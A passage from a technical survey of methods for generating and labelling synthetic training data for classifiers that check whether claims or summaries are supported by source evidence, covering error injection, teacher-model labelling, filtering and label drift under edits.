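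The data was still better than FactCC's. Utama and colleagues trained RoBERTa, another small encoder, on MNLI plus 100,000 examples from one of several other datasets, and tested it on four benchmarks of real summaries:

| Training data | FactCC test set | Ranksum | QAGS | SummEval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI only | 57.9 | 51.4 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 51.4 |
| MNLI + FactCC | 73.9 | 67.3 | 73.5 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
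| MNLI + Falsesum | 83.5 | 72.9 | 75.1 | 65.2 | 74.2 |

The figures are balanced accuracies in percent, except for Ranksum, which measures how often the model ranks a correct summary first. The largest improvement over FactCC's data was on FactCC's test set. Better errors may not account for all of this improvement, because Falsesum's supported claims are also more realistic. People wrote them as summaries, while FactCC's are sentences from the article.

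Removing the intrinsic errors lowered the overall score by 5.0 points, and removing the extrinsic ones lowered it by 2.2. Utama and colleagues think intrinsic errors matter more here because they are more common in benchmarks built from this kind of news. The score fell by 1.1 points without both the true and false versions of the same summary, which show the classifier two similar sentences with different labels.

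Falsesum's errors are also harder to spot without the article than FactCC's. A RoBERTa model that saw only the claim predicted the label correctly 82% of the time on FactCC's data and 69% of the time on Falsesum's. Claims such as "coach Bordeaux" are easy to recognise as edited. Falsesum's errors still leave noticeable traces, though, since random guessing would be right only about 50% of the time.

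### Rewording claims with language models

Leemann and colleagues use only label-keeping edits, which reword the claims that their generator has already written. There are three kinds, and together they produce twelve new versions of each claim:

| Edit | Method | Versions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refilling | Mask 20% of the words and have a language model fill the gap | 6 | The Leeds plant produces pumps for hospitals and employs 240 people. It opened in March 2011. |
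| Paraphrase | Rewrite the whole claim with a T5 model trained for paraphrasing | 3 | The factory in Leeds, which opened in March 2011, makes hospital pumps and has 240 employees. |
| Deletion | Remove one random sentence | 3 | The Leeds plant makes hospital pumps and employs 240 people. |

For refilling, the program masks a run of consecutive words, three in this claim, such as "makes hospital pumps". It does this in two places, and Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, fills each gap in three ways. The prompt includes the original text, the approximate number of missing words, and instructions to preserve the meaning and to fill the gaps "with additional details". The last instruction is somewhat awkward, because "makes portable hospital pumps" would satisfy it even though the evidence doesn't mention that the pumps are portable.

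Deletion needs no language model and can't add anything false, but it gives little variety when claims are short. A two-sentence claim allows only two different deletions, so at least one of the three versions is a duplicate. Deleting the first sentence of the Leeds claim also leaves "It opened in March 2011", where "it" no longer refers to anything. None of the three edits is certain to keep the label.

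Leemann and colleagues tested each edit separately on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. They trained three base models on each version of the data and averaged the results:

| Edits | Mean ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.818 |
| Refilling only | 0.842 |
| Paraphrase only | 0.806 |
| Deletion only | 0.833 |
| All three | 0.855 |

Paraphrasing lowered the average score only because the weakest of the three models did worse with it. The other two improved with every edit, including paraphrase, which raised their scores by 0.009 and 0.018. The weakest model did worse with each edit on its own, and paraphrase lowered its score from 0.772 to 0.711. It improved only when the data included all three edits, to 0.806. For the two stronger models, using all three edits scored within 0.004 of refilling alone. The evidence for combining edits therefore comes mostly from one weak model and one task.

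Variety also isn't enough by itself. In all these runs, a selection step chose which original and edited claims to keep. When Leemann and colleagues chose at random instead, adding edited claims lowered DeBERTa's average score on their four tasks from 0.858 to 0.835. With the selection step, the score rose to 0.878. The dataset was the same size each time, so the randomly chosen edited claims replaced better examples.

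### Injecting errors of a known type

A pipeline that introduces an error into a claim can also record what is wrong. Suppose a language model has instructions to introduce a wrong number and changes "240 people" to "420 people". The instructions give the type of error, and comparing the two versions gives its location, or span. The original sentence serves as the correction, and the model can write an explanation as it makes the change. For an error in a real answer, a person would have to find, classify, explain and correct the mistake.

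Kryściński and colleagues took advantage of this in 2019. Their program recorded where each claim came from in the article and which words it had changed, and a variant of the classifier, FactCCX, learned to mark both. Its balanced accuracy was slightly lower, at 72.9%, but with its marks, annotators checking summaries took 178 seconds per claim instead of 225. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low.

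*InFi-Check* uses language models to produce a much wider range of errors. It has six error types, which could look like this for the Leeds plant:

| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | The Leeds plant repairs hospital pumps. |
| Entity | The person or thing | The Leeds plant makes hospital beds. |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | The Leeds plant opened in May 2011. |
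| Co-reference | Who or what a statement refers to | The Leeds plant makes pumps for a hospital that employs 240 people. |
| Discourse link | The order of events, or cause and effect | The Leeds plant employed 240 people before it opened. |
| Extrinsic | An addition that isn't in the evidence | The Leeds plant, the largest in the region, makes hospital pumps. |

Nine editing strategies produce these six types. Some are swaps like FactCC's, but a language model makes them, so the results are more natural. Others imitate subtler mistakes. One states a prediction as fact, so a company that forecast growth is said to have grown. Another changes a phrase's meaning by shortening it, for example from "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue". A third merges two sentences and attributes the actions in both to one subject.

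The pipeline starts by producing error-free claims. A language model summarises a news or encyclopedia article, and another rewrites any sentence that fails the three-model vote on its evidence, until every sentence passes. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet then analyses the summary, makes one of the nine edits and justifies the change. This produces up to nine false versions of each summary, in addition to the original. The final training set has 15,660 samples from 1,263 documents, and 3,489 of them contain no injected error. Each sample includes the relevant evidence and a verdict for every sentence in the claim. For the false sentence, it also includes the error type, an explanation and a correction.

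When expert annotators checked 100 of these samples, they agreed that the injected error was valid in 95. In three of the other five, the sentence labelled false was correct, and the remaining two had the wrong error type or a faulty explanation. But only 78 samples had no problems. In 11, a sentence labelled as supported contained a mistake, and in six the listed evidence was incomplete. The injected errors were thus more reliable than the text around them. If a claim already contains an injected error, a mistake in another sentence doesn't change the claim's overall label, but it trains the classifier to accept a false sentence.

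Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Diagnosis*, built a similar pipeline, the Hallucination Diagnosis Generator, which covers reasoning and mathematics as well as summaries. Language models write tasks and answers based on Wikipedia articles, and the pipeline then changes them in three ways:

- It injects an error into the answer. In a summary, this can be a wrong name or detail, such as "420 people". In a reasoning task, it alters one step, for example by calculating that a plant opened in 2011 had been open for 12 years in 2021.
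- It replaces exact information with a vague expression, such as "nearly 250 people" for 240. It does this only in summaries, since mathematical answers have to be exact.
- It edits the evidence, either adding irrelevant information to make the task harder or, much as MiniCheck's data does, leaving out something that the answer depends on.

Liu, Yang and colleagues regard the vague versions as plausible but not strictly faithful to the source, though such borderline claims could be classified differently. They then use four models, including GPT-4.1 and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, to help decide whether each sample contains a hallucination. The final dataset has 18,453 samples, 5,999 of which contain hallucinations.

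The extra labels take a little more work to produce in this pipeline. When it deletes a fact from the evidence, the answer stays the same, so comparing two versions of the answer doesn't show which sentence has lost its support. A language model, Qwen3-32B, adds the sentence-level locations and the explanations at the end. It also estimates each task's difficulty from the number of reasoning steps.

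### How the resulting classifiers performed

*InFi-Check* trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, to produce the full sentence-by-sentence analysis. On 519 test samples from the same pipeline, they had to identify the error type or recognise that there was no error. Across these seven categories, the Llama model averaged 90.9% accuracy and the Qwen model 92.3%. GPT-4o, the best of the larger models that were prompted without this training, averaged 64.7% and found almost none of the discourse link errors.

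Part of this lead comes from testing the two classifiers on errors from the same pipeline that produced their training data. When DeepSeek-V3.2 injected the errors instead, their scores fell to 80.7% and 81.5%. On FRANK, a set of model-written summaries in which people marked errors the models had made unprompted, the classifiers averaged only 35.5% and 38.7%, though GPT-4o scored lower, at 31.8%. Many FRANK summaries contain several types of error, but the classifiers usually name only the main one, so these figures somewhat understate their ability.

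The error types may be more useful in training than in the output. On six benchmarks that require only a verdict of supported or unsupported, the Qwen-based classifier had an average macro F1 of 83.7, compared with 72.5 for the same model before training, 81.4 for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck and 85.9 for GPT-5. A version that *InFi-Check* trained on the same samples with only the two basic labels averaged about 70, below the 74 that the untrained model achieved with a simple yes/no prompt. Training on injected errors therefore improved the classifier's performance on other data only when the samples included the detailed analysis.

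This doesn't prove that the error types made the difference, because the full version also learned to cite evidence, explain its verdicts and write corrections. On the pipeline's own test set, the Llama-based classifier's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 75.0% without explanations and corrections, to 69.9% without the cited evidence, and to 61.2% when it no longer worked through the claim sentence by sentence.

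The detailed analysis makes the two classifiers too slow to use as a filter in most live applications, since they need about 34 and 38 seconds for a long document and claim. They also raise more false alarms. The Qwen-based one wrongly reported errors in 30 of 252 clean claims, compared with about 20 for GPT-4o. Some of these false alarms involved harmless shortening, which is easy to confuse with the injected errors that shorten a phrase too far.

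Liu, Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller classifier, HDM-4B-RL, which is based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. It reports a verdict, an explanation, the false passages and a corrected answer. The reward for each report is

R = R_struct + 0.5 × R_acc + 0.5 × R_loc

where R_struct measures whether the report has the required fields, R_acc is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and R_loc measures how well the report locates the errors. A well-formed report is thus worth twice as much as a correct verdict. For R_loc, a marked passage earns credit only if it contains a false sentence or is contained in one, and the credit is the shorter length divided by the longer. If the false sentence is "It opened in May 2011" and the report marks only "in May 2011", the credit is 3/5, counting in words. The program adds up the credit for all marked passages and divides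 by the number of false sentences. Marking a correct sentence costs nothing, so a report that marked every sentence would still earn full credit for location.

HDM-4B-RL had an average macro F1 of 79.7 on seven detection datasets, compared with 77.3 for Lynx, a specialised detector twice its size, and 82.6 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Qwen3-4B scored 76.7 without the extra training, so most of this ability came from the base model. In the detailed results of *From Detection to Diagnosis*, Lynx scored 87.0 on HaluEval, the largest of the seven datasets, and HDM-4B-RL scored 84.0. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which states that the model surpasses earlier detectors on HaluEval.

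To test the other parts of the report, Liu, Yang and colleagues used 285 summaries that all contained errors. HDM-4B-RL rejected 92.3% of them, but this figure is not very informative because a model that rejected everything would score 100%. On a measure of locating the errors, calculated much like R_loc, HDM-4B-RL scored 58.7%, compared with 59.1% for GPT-4.1 with a single prompt and 64.9% for Qwen3-32B. Only 48.5% of the passages that HDM-4B-RL marked matched the summary word for word, so a program that highlights errors would often fail to find the passage in the text.

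## Labelling the claims with a teacher model

Prompts and edits both produce claims with an intended label, but some of those labels are wrong. Many pipelines therefore use another model, the teacher, to check each claim's label against the evidence. Others rely on the teacher for all the labels.

A teacher can return a hard label, a score or a rationale. For the claim "The Leeds plant makes hospital pumps and employs 420 people", the hard label would be 0. A score of 0.08 would give the same verdict and show how confident the teacher is. A rationale would explain that the evidence gives the number of employees as 240.

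The simplest way to use a teacher model is to take its verdict as the training label. The teacher can also filter claims that already have a label from another source, such as the generator's instructions. The pipeline then discards any claim whose label doesn't match the teacher's verdict.

A score can also set how strongly each example pulls the student towards one label or the other. If p is the student's estimate of the probability that the claim is supported, and r is the teacher's certainty score, the training loss is

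loss = −[ r × log p + (1 − r) × log(1 − p) ]

When r is 0.08, the student learns almost entirely from the label 0. When r is 0.5, the loss is lowest if p is also 0.5, so the student learns to make uncertain predictions for such claims. WeCheck, a classifier from 2023, learned from probabilistic labels that combined the scores of several other checkers. Leemann and colleagues use scores only to choose which claims to keep. Every claim they keep has a label of 0 or 1 and counts equally in training.

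### Labelling errors that models make unprompted

Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, left all the labelling to the teacher. Their method has three steps:

1. Five versions of T5, the largest with 11 billion parameters, learn to summarise from XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.
2. Each version summarises news articles from another collection, CNN/DailyMail.
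3. FLAN-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, reads each article and summary and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the summary follows from the article.

Nothing in these steps asks for an error. The summarisers make mistakes anyway, and the smaller ones make more:

| Summariser | Summaries | Share that FLAN-PaLM labelled unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 278,141 | 68% |
| T5-base | 279,657 | 42% |
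| T5-large | 277,667 | 30% |
| T5-3B | 274,759 | 17% |
| T5-11B | 273,238 | 14% |

This mixture of models produces varied errors, but it may also let the student learn to recognise a weak summariser's style instead of checking whether a summary is supported. T5-small wrote 40% of the unsupported summaries and only 10% of the supported ones. Drawing equal numbers of supported and unsupported summaries from each summariser would prevent this.

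Gekhman and colleagues balanced the two labels across the whole dataset, which left about 950,000 examples, and trained T5-11B on these and ANLI. The model's average ROC-AUC was 0.878 on the five summarisation datasets in TRUE, a human-labelled benchmark, compared with 0.827 when it was trained on ANLI alone. The teacher, FLAN-PaLM, averaged 0.849. The student scored higher than the teacher on all five datasets, though it is about a fiftieth of the size.

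The method also needs no language-specific tools, whereas Falsesum relies on a parser. Gekhman and colleagues made a second dataset in English, French, Spanish and German and used it to train a multilingual model. Its ROC-AUC improved in 35 of 45 languages, most of which were not in the new data.

### The case against edited summaries

Gekhman and colleagues designed the method as an alternative to datasets such as FactCC's and Falsesum's. They object that the edits in those datasets cover only the kinds of error that the designers thought of, that the text keeps the style of a human writer, and that some edits fail to make the claim false. In one example, an article describes a fire engine that sank into a "water-logged sinkhole". Falsesum changed a summary to say that water nearly swallowed the engine, and labelled it unsupported even though it is still true.

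To compare the methods fairly, they took 100,000 examples from each dataset, all based on CNN/DailyMail articles, and combined them with ANLI to train T5-11B. They then tested the models separately on summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles. FactEdit and DocNLI are two further datasets that contain edited errors. The figures are ROC-AUC:

| Training data | CNN/DailyMail tests | XSum tests | TRUE average |
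|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 0.811 | 0.850 | 0.820 |
| ANLI + FactEdit | 0.830 | 0.740 | 0.784 |
| ANLI + DocNLI | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.800 |
| ANLI + FactCC | 0.842 | 0.813 | 0.824 |
| ANLI + Falsesum | 0.878 | 0.754 | 0.808 |
| ANLI + TrueTeacher | 0.879 | 0.860 | 0.864 |

Falsesum's data works as well as TrueTeacher's on the kind of article it came from. On XSum articles, however, adding any set of edited claims made the model worse than training it on ANLI alone, and only TrueTeacher's data improved it.

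Gekhman and colleagues call the XSum tests out-of-domain and conclude that their data is robust to a change of domain. However, only the articles were out-of-domain. TrueTeacher's summarisers were trained on XSum, so its training claims were already in the style of XSum summaries, unlike the claims in the other datasets. The comparison therefore shows that training on claims in the target domain's style helps, but it is weaker evidence that the method would work with an unfamiliar style.

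The advantage could also come from better labels. To separate the two effects, Gekhman and colleagues had FLAN-PaLM relabel Falsesum's claims. They also flipped some of TrueTeacher's labels at random, to bring their accuracy down to an estimate of Falsesum's:

| Claims | Labels | T5-11B | T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsesum | Falsesum's own | 0.808 | 0.735 |
| Falsesum | FLAN-PaLM | 0.853 | 0.789 |
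| TrueTeacher | FLAN-PaLM, with extra errors | 0.855 | 0.791 |
| TrueTeacher | FLAN-PaLM | 0.864 | 0.819 |

Relabelling alone raised T5-11B's score by 4.5 points, out of the 5.6 that separate the first row from the last. A developer who already has a large set of edited claims could therefore get most of the benefit by relabelling them with a good teacher model.

Collecting natural errors also becomes harder as models improve. The best summariser here made mistakes in about one summary in seven, and a current model would make far fewer. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason for injecting errors into HaluCheck, their benchmark of about 42,000 pairs of correct and altered texts. They add that natural errors are unpredictable and vary from model to model.

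### Which teacher produces the best student

Leemann and colleagues tested several teachers in the same pipeline, which favoured claims whose score agreed with the label in the generator's instructions. The student was always DeBERTa, and the figures are average ROC-AUC over four datasets:

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best NLI model for each dataset | 0.864 | 0.878 |
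| GPT-4o | 0.883 | 0.865 |
| DeBERTa itself | 0.708 | 0.863 |

The NLI teachers were a model from Vectara for the two RAGTruth tasks and AlignScore for the other two datasets. The student scored higher than its NLI teacher on three of the four, but on SummEdits it scored 0.883 to the teacher's 0.894.

GPT-4o was the best checker but a worse teacher than the NLI models. The difference was largest on RAGTruth's summaries, where GPT-4o scored 0.892 and its student 0.808. Vectara's model scored 0.805 there, and its student scored 0.837. Leemann and colleagues suspect that language models give unreliable certainty scores. A model can rank claims well and still be overconfident about its mistakes, which matters when a pipeline uses the scores to decide what to keep.

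Automatic tuning set the weight that the selection step gave to agreement between score and label. For RAGTruth's summaries, this weight was about 199 with Vectara's model and 0.06 with GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's scores had almost no influence on that student. GPT-4o scored only the original claims. Checking every edited version with a large model would have cost too much, so NLI models checked those in all three cases.

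DeBERTa could teach itself because training on prompted claims alone had already brought it to 0.858. The full pipeline added 0.005 to that score with DeBERTa as its own teacher, 0.007 with GPT-4o and 0.020 with the best NLI models, so the choice of teacher made only a small difference.

### Labelling real claims instead

A developer with plenty of real answers can skip the generator and have a teacher label those answers directly. This is called pseudo-labelling, and Leemann and colleagues found it "a surprisingly strong baseline". In each cell below, the first figure is the teacher's own ROC-AUC, and the second is that of a DeBERTa model trained on its labels:

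| Teacher | RAGTruth summaries | RAGTruth questions | LFQA-Verification | SummEdits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.729 → 0.737 | 0.822 → 0.836 | 0.904 → 0.870 | 0.894 → 0.874 |
| Vectara | 0.805 → 0.814 | 0.854 → 0.879 | 0.648 → 0.879 | 0.590 → 0.805 |
| GPT-4o | 0.892 → 0.828 | 0.865 → 0.866 | 0.896 → 0.876 | 0.880 → 0.878 |

The synthetic pipeline with its best teachers scored 0.837, 0.867, 0.925 and 0.883 on the same datasets, higher than GPT-4o's pseudo-labels on three of the four. Its average was 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the pseudo-labels. But most of that lead comes from the very small LFQA-Verification dataset. On the other three datasets, the pipeline averaged 0.862 and the pseudo-labels averaged 0.857.

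With GPT-4o as the teacher in both cases, the synthetic pipeline averaged 0.865 and pseudo-labelling 0.862, so pseudo-labelling is the sensible first choice for a company with a few thousand logged answers. It needs no generator, edits or selection step, and its claims are the kind the classifier will be used on. Synthetic claims are more useful when there are few real ones, or when the system makes so few mistakes that the logs contain hardly any unsupported claims.

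### How a student can outperform its teacher

Several of these students did better than the models that labelled their data. One reason is that random errors average out over many examples. Let α be the share of supported claims that the teacher wrongly rejects, and β the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts. If p is the true probability that a claim is supported, and the errors fall at random within each class, the probability that the teacher labels the claim supported is

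q = β + (1 − α − β) × p

As long as α + β < 1, q rises whenever p rises, so a student that learned q perfectly would rank claims in the right order and have the same ROC-AUC as one trained on perfect labels. Each of the teacher's mistakes affects a single verdict, while the student learns the overall pattern.

In practice, a student model has limited data, and random label errors make the pattern harder to learn. When Gekhman and colleagues flipped labels to raise the share of wrong ones from 11% to about 16.5%, ROC-AUC fell by 0.009 for T5-11B and by 0.028 for the much smaller T5-base.

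Even random errors can shift the threshold if they mostly go one way. Ten researchers with experience of the task checked 100 of TrueTeacher's examples, half with each label, and found 89 labels correct. Ten of the 11 errors were unsupported summaries that FLAN-PaLM had accepted. The teacher therefore rejects about 2% of supported claims (α) and accepts about 17% of unsupported ones (β). At these rates, the probability q that the teacher accepts a claim reaches 0.5 when the probability p that the claim is supported is only 0.41. A student with the default threshold would accept some claims that are more likely unsupported than supported, and ROC-AUC can't reveal this because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

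A student can also outperform its teacher because it trains on text from the target domain, which the teacher may never have seen. Gekhman and colleagues think this contributed to their student's lead, as did having only one task to learn. Training on the target domain probably also explains some of the large jumps in the pseudo-labelling results, since DeBERTa had not previously been trained on RAGTruth's template of questions and numbered passages.

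The student may also learn from labels that didn't come from the teacher. On LFQA-Verification, AlignScore ranks claims well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.904, but a threshold of 0.5 separates them poorly, giving a balanced accuracy of only 59.4%. The student it helped to train reached 77.6%, because the generator's instructions supplied the labels and AlignScore only influenced which claims stayed in the data.

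*FaithLens* is a similar case. Si and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a large reasoning model, write a chain of reasoning and an explanation for each training example. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate the teacher's reasoning and explanations. The student's average macro F1 on 12 datasets was 82.6, below the teacher's 84.4. It overtook the teacher, with 86.4, only after reinforcement learning on a further 16,714 examples from *FactCG*. The reward depended on the labels that came with those examples, so the student was not learning only from its teacher.

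Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, which are mistakes the teacher makes on every claim of a certain kind. If a teacher always accepts "about 250 people" when the evidence gives 240, the student has no examples from which to learn that a strict reader would object, and more data from the same teacher reinforces the error.

In the pseudo-labelling results, DeBERTa seems to have learned some of its teacher's systematic errors. Its score on SummEdits fell from 0.876 before any further training to 0.805 after training on labels from Vectara's model, which scores only 0.590 there. With about 2,700 examples, purely random errors would be less likely to lower the score this much. DeBERTa still scored far higher than its teacher, probably because it was already better at classifying these summaries and was trained on each label only once.

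### Asking the teacher an easier question

A developer can also get better labels from the same teacher by giving it an easier task, such as the single facts and short passages in MiniCheck's document-to-claim method. Leemann and colleagues do something similar for edited claims. Suppose the teacher has already scored this claim against the evidence:

> The Leeds plant makes hospital pumps and employs 240 people.

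A paraphrase reads "The factory in Leeds, which has 240 employees, makes pumps for hospitals." The teacher compares it with the original claim rather than with the full evidence, which in a real system may be several pages long. A formula then combines the result with the earlier score.

The two sentences are short and similar, and NLI models have seen many such pairs in training. PAWS, for example, is a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but are only sometimes paraphrases. Leemann and colleagues argue that this will make the teacher more reliable, but they didn't measure its accuracy on the two tasks.

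Their tuning results offer some indirect support. On all four datasets, tuning chose a model for comparing claims with their edited versions that was worse than the main teacher at checking claims against evidence. For RAGTruth's questions it chose DeBERTa, which can hardly check a claim against retrieved passages but can evidently still be useful for judging paraphrases. But the validation sets were small, so some of these choices may be due to chance.

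Splitting the claim is not enough by itself. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 break claims into atomic facts, usually two to four per claim, and ran ten classifiers and language models on the separate facts. No model's average changed by more than half a point, despite the extra checks. This test kept the documents at full length, whereas *MiniCheck* shortens the evidence as well as the claim, and shortening the evidence may matter more. The models tested were also fairly strong already, and a weaker teacher might gain more.

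### Keeping only the examples on which models agree

When a label and a teacher's verdict come from separate sources, their agreement is good evidence that both are right. If the generator gets 5% of labels wrong, the teacher gets 10% wrong, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 86% of the claims. Only 0.6% of those will have the wrong label. But both models are likely to get the same difficult claims wrong, so the reduction in label errors is smaller than this.

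More accurate labels don't necessarily produce a better student. Gekhman and colleagues asked FLAN-PaLM "Are you sure that the summary can be inferred from the document?" about every summary it had labelled supported, and dropped the summary if the answer was no. This removed 15% of the data and raised label accuracy by about five percentage points, but the student's ROC-AUC was 0.860 with the filter and 0.864 without it. They think the original labels were good enough and the student was robust to the remaining errors.

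Si and colleagues had much better results with filtering. They started from about 35,500 examples, which were MiniCheck's synthetic data and its selection from ANLI, and applied three filters in turn:

| Filter | Keeps an example if | Examples removed | Macro F1 without this filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | DeepSeek's verdict matches the existing label | 14,258 | 83.5 |
| Explanation | The explanation makes a small model more confident in the correct label | 4,363 | 85.8 |
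| Diversity | The example helps the small model with at least half of a varied test group | 5,004 | 85.0 |

The small model is Llama 3.1 8B, which later becomes the student. The explanation filter measures this model's perplexity on the correct label, which for a one-word answer is 1 divided by the probability the model assigns to that word. If an explanation raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.8, perplexity falls from 1.43 to 1.25, and the filter keeps the example.

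The diversity filter sorts the examples into ten clusters of similar documents and claims and takes the most central example from each. It then adds the candidate to the prompt as a demonstration and keeps it if this lowers the model's perplexity on the correct label for at least five of the ten central examples.

Only 11,929 examples passed all three filters, a third of the original number. The student scored 86.4 when trained on these and 81.2 when trained on everything, with the same reinforcement learning afterwards. Without the explanation filter, the quality of the student's explanations, as rated by GPT-4.1, fell from 90.4 to 83.4 out of 100. Removing the diversity filter raised the standard deviation of the student's scores across the 12 datasets from 4.6 to 6.4.

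The label filter made the most difference to accuracy, which seems to contradict *TrueTeacher*. This is probably because the two students learn different things. TrueTeacher's student learns only a label, so a wrong label only adds a little noise. Si and colleagues' student also learns to write DeepSeek's reasoning, followed by the original dataset's label. When DeepSeek disagrees with that label, the example contains an argument for one verdict followed by the opposite verdict. Without the filter, about 40% of the examples would be like this, and a student trained on them might well stop relying on its own reasoning. Such filters are probably more useful when the teacher supplies rationales.

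Qiu and colleagues set a stricter condition for HaluCheck. Three models from different families, Qwen3.5, GLM-4.7 and Llama 4 Maverick, each inject errors into part of the source material. All three then score every altered text on criteria such as whether the error is valid and whether the text reads naturally. A text enters the dataset only if all three scores are above a threshold. Using several families reduces the chance that a text passes because of one model's blind spots, though the model that altered a text is always one of the three that score it.

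Human reviewers checked 100 samples from each part of the dataset and found 95% to 100% of them valid. In ordinary text, 98% of individual edits were valid, but only 84% to 92% were valid in records of AI agents carrying out tasks. These figures are good, but Qiu and colleagues don't report how many texts the judges rejected or how accurate the labels were before filtering, so it's unclear how much the filter helped.

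HaluCheck's value for fact-consistency classifiers is also uncertain. Its text part tests whether statements are true in the world and provides no evidence to compare them with. When Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on samples from the dataset, the models improved on HaluCheck's test set and on an outside set of Chinese texts, but got worse on outside sets of English texts and agent records. Careful filtering had made the labels reliable, but it didn't make the errors resemble those in other datasets.

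### The hard examples that filters remove

An agreement filter can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the teacher misjudges. "The Leeds plant opened in the first half of 2011" is supported, because March is in the first half of the year. A weak teacher might miss this and reject the claim, and the filter would then discard an example the student could have learned from.

Requiring several models to agree skews the dataset further toward easy examples. Suppose each of three judges approves a correctly labelled example 98% of the time if it is easy and 60% of the time if it is hard. If they judge independently, all three will approve 94% of the easy examples but only 22% of the hard ones. A dataset that started with equal numbers of both would end up with more than four easy examples for every hard one. Judges that tend to make the same mistakes would skew it less, but they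 would also catch fewer wrong labels.

Si and colleagues' figures suggest that filtering labels with DeepSeek removed many correctly labelled examples. MiniCheck's own check implies that roughly 3,000 of its 14,000 synthetic labels are wrong. Even if DeepSeek rejected all of these, more than 11,000 of the examples it rejected must have had correct synthetic labels or come from ANLI, where people assigned the labels. For all its rejections to be right, about half of the 21,000 ANLI labels would have to be wrong. It is far more likely that DeepSeek was often wrong, because the ANLI examples were ones that earlier models had got wrong.

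The filter still improved the student, so in this case consistent reasoning mattered more than the lost examples. Si and colleagues added the diversity filter partly because label filtering "can retain too many easy samples". But the diversity filter can only remove more examples, so it makes the remaining data more varied without restoring any hard claims that DeepSeek got wrong.

A developer can measure the loss by having people label a random sample of the rejected claims. At Seo and colleagues' pace of four minutes per example, 100 claims would take one person less than seven hours. If most of the rejected labels are correct, the developer could replace the unanimous vote with a majority vote, or keep the disputed claims and label them with a stronger teacher.

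## How edited claims lose their labels, and how the loss is tracked

When a pipeline rewords a claim, the new version normally inherits the label of its parent, the claim before the edit. Each edit makes it more likely that the inherited label is wrong. This growing chance of a wrong label is label drift. (In the monitoring of deployed models, the same phrase means a change in the proportions of the classes, which is a different problem.)

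All three of Leemann and colleagues' edits can cause it, and in both directions. The evidence here is still that the Leeds plant opened in March 2011, makes hospital pumps and employs 240 people:

| Edit | Supported claim becomes unsupported | Unsupported claim becomes supported |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "employs 240 people" → "employs 240 engineers" | "employs 420 people" → "employs more than 200 people" |
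| Refilled gap | "opened in March 2011" → "opened in early March 2011" | "The plant exports to Norway" → "The plant makes hospital pumps" |
| Deletion | "The Leeds plant makes hospital pumps. It opened in March 2011." → "It opened in March 2011." | "The Leeds plant opened in 2011. It exports to Norway." → "The Leeds plant opened in 2011." |

The deletion in the middle column is a problem only if "it" now seems to refer to something else, such as a parent company the user asked about.

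In *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation*, Sancheti, Srinivasan and Rudinger (2022) paraphrased examples from SICK, an NLI dataset of short picture descriptions, checked 1,253 of the results by hand, and found that 218 (about 17%) had the wrong label. Adding ordinary paraphrases to the SICK training data hardly changed classifiers' accuracy on the normal test set (93.8% without them, 93.7% with them), but lowered it from 83.0% to 69.7% on those 218 examples. With paraphrases from a model trained to write exact equivalents on request, accuracy on the 218 examples was 78.0%.

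Many pipelines still let edited claims inherit their labels. In *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) back-translate the document and the claim, and keep the original label provided the facts have not changed. They acknowledge that changing a name, quantity, date or negation could make that label wrong. Their classifier still reached a macro F1 of 81.0 on LLM-AggreFact with 2% of FactCG's training data, so the inherited labels were probably right most of the time.

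The risk increases when a model edits its own output repeatedly. In one example from *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B translated an English news article into Thai and back several times, introducing new distortions along the way. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a language model rephrased medical notes five times in a row. Models trained on the rephrased notes remained about as good at predicting hospital readmission, but they became gradually worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on fine details. Losing a detail rarely makes a supported claim unsupported, but it can make an unsupported claim supported if that detail was the only error.

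### Updating the certainty score after each edit

Leemann and colleagues keep the inherited label but track how far to trust it. For the original claims, the certainty score r is the teacher's estimate of the probability that the evidence supports the claim. After an edit, a teacher compares the parent claim with the edited one and estimates the probability, t, that the parent entails the edited claim.

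The formula for the new score assumes that t is also the probability that the edit kept the correct label. The edited claim can then be supported in two ways. Either the parent was supported and the edit kept the label, which has probability r × t, or the parent was unsupported and the edit reversed the label, which has probability (1 − r) × (1 − t). Adding the two gives

r′ = r × t + (1 − r) × (1 − t)

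If r is 0.9 and t is 0.95, the new score is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86.

The effect of several edits is easier to see with 2r − 1 in place of r. This quantity is 1 for a claim that is certainly supported, −1 for one that is certainly unsupported, and 0 when r is 0.5. Substituting the formula for r′ gives

2r′ − 1 = 4rt − 2r − 2t + 1 = (2r − 1)(2t − 1)

Each edit therefore multiplies the remaining certainty by 2t − 1. If the initial score is r₀ and every edit has the same t, the score after n edits is given by

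2rₙ − 1 = (2r₀ − 1)(2t − 1)ⁿ

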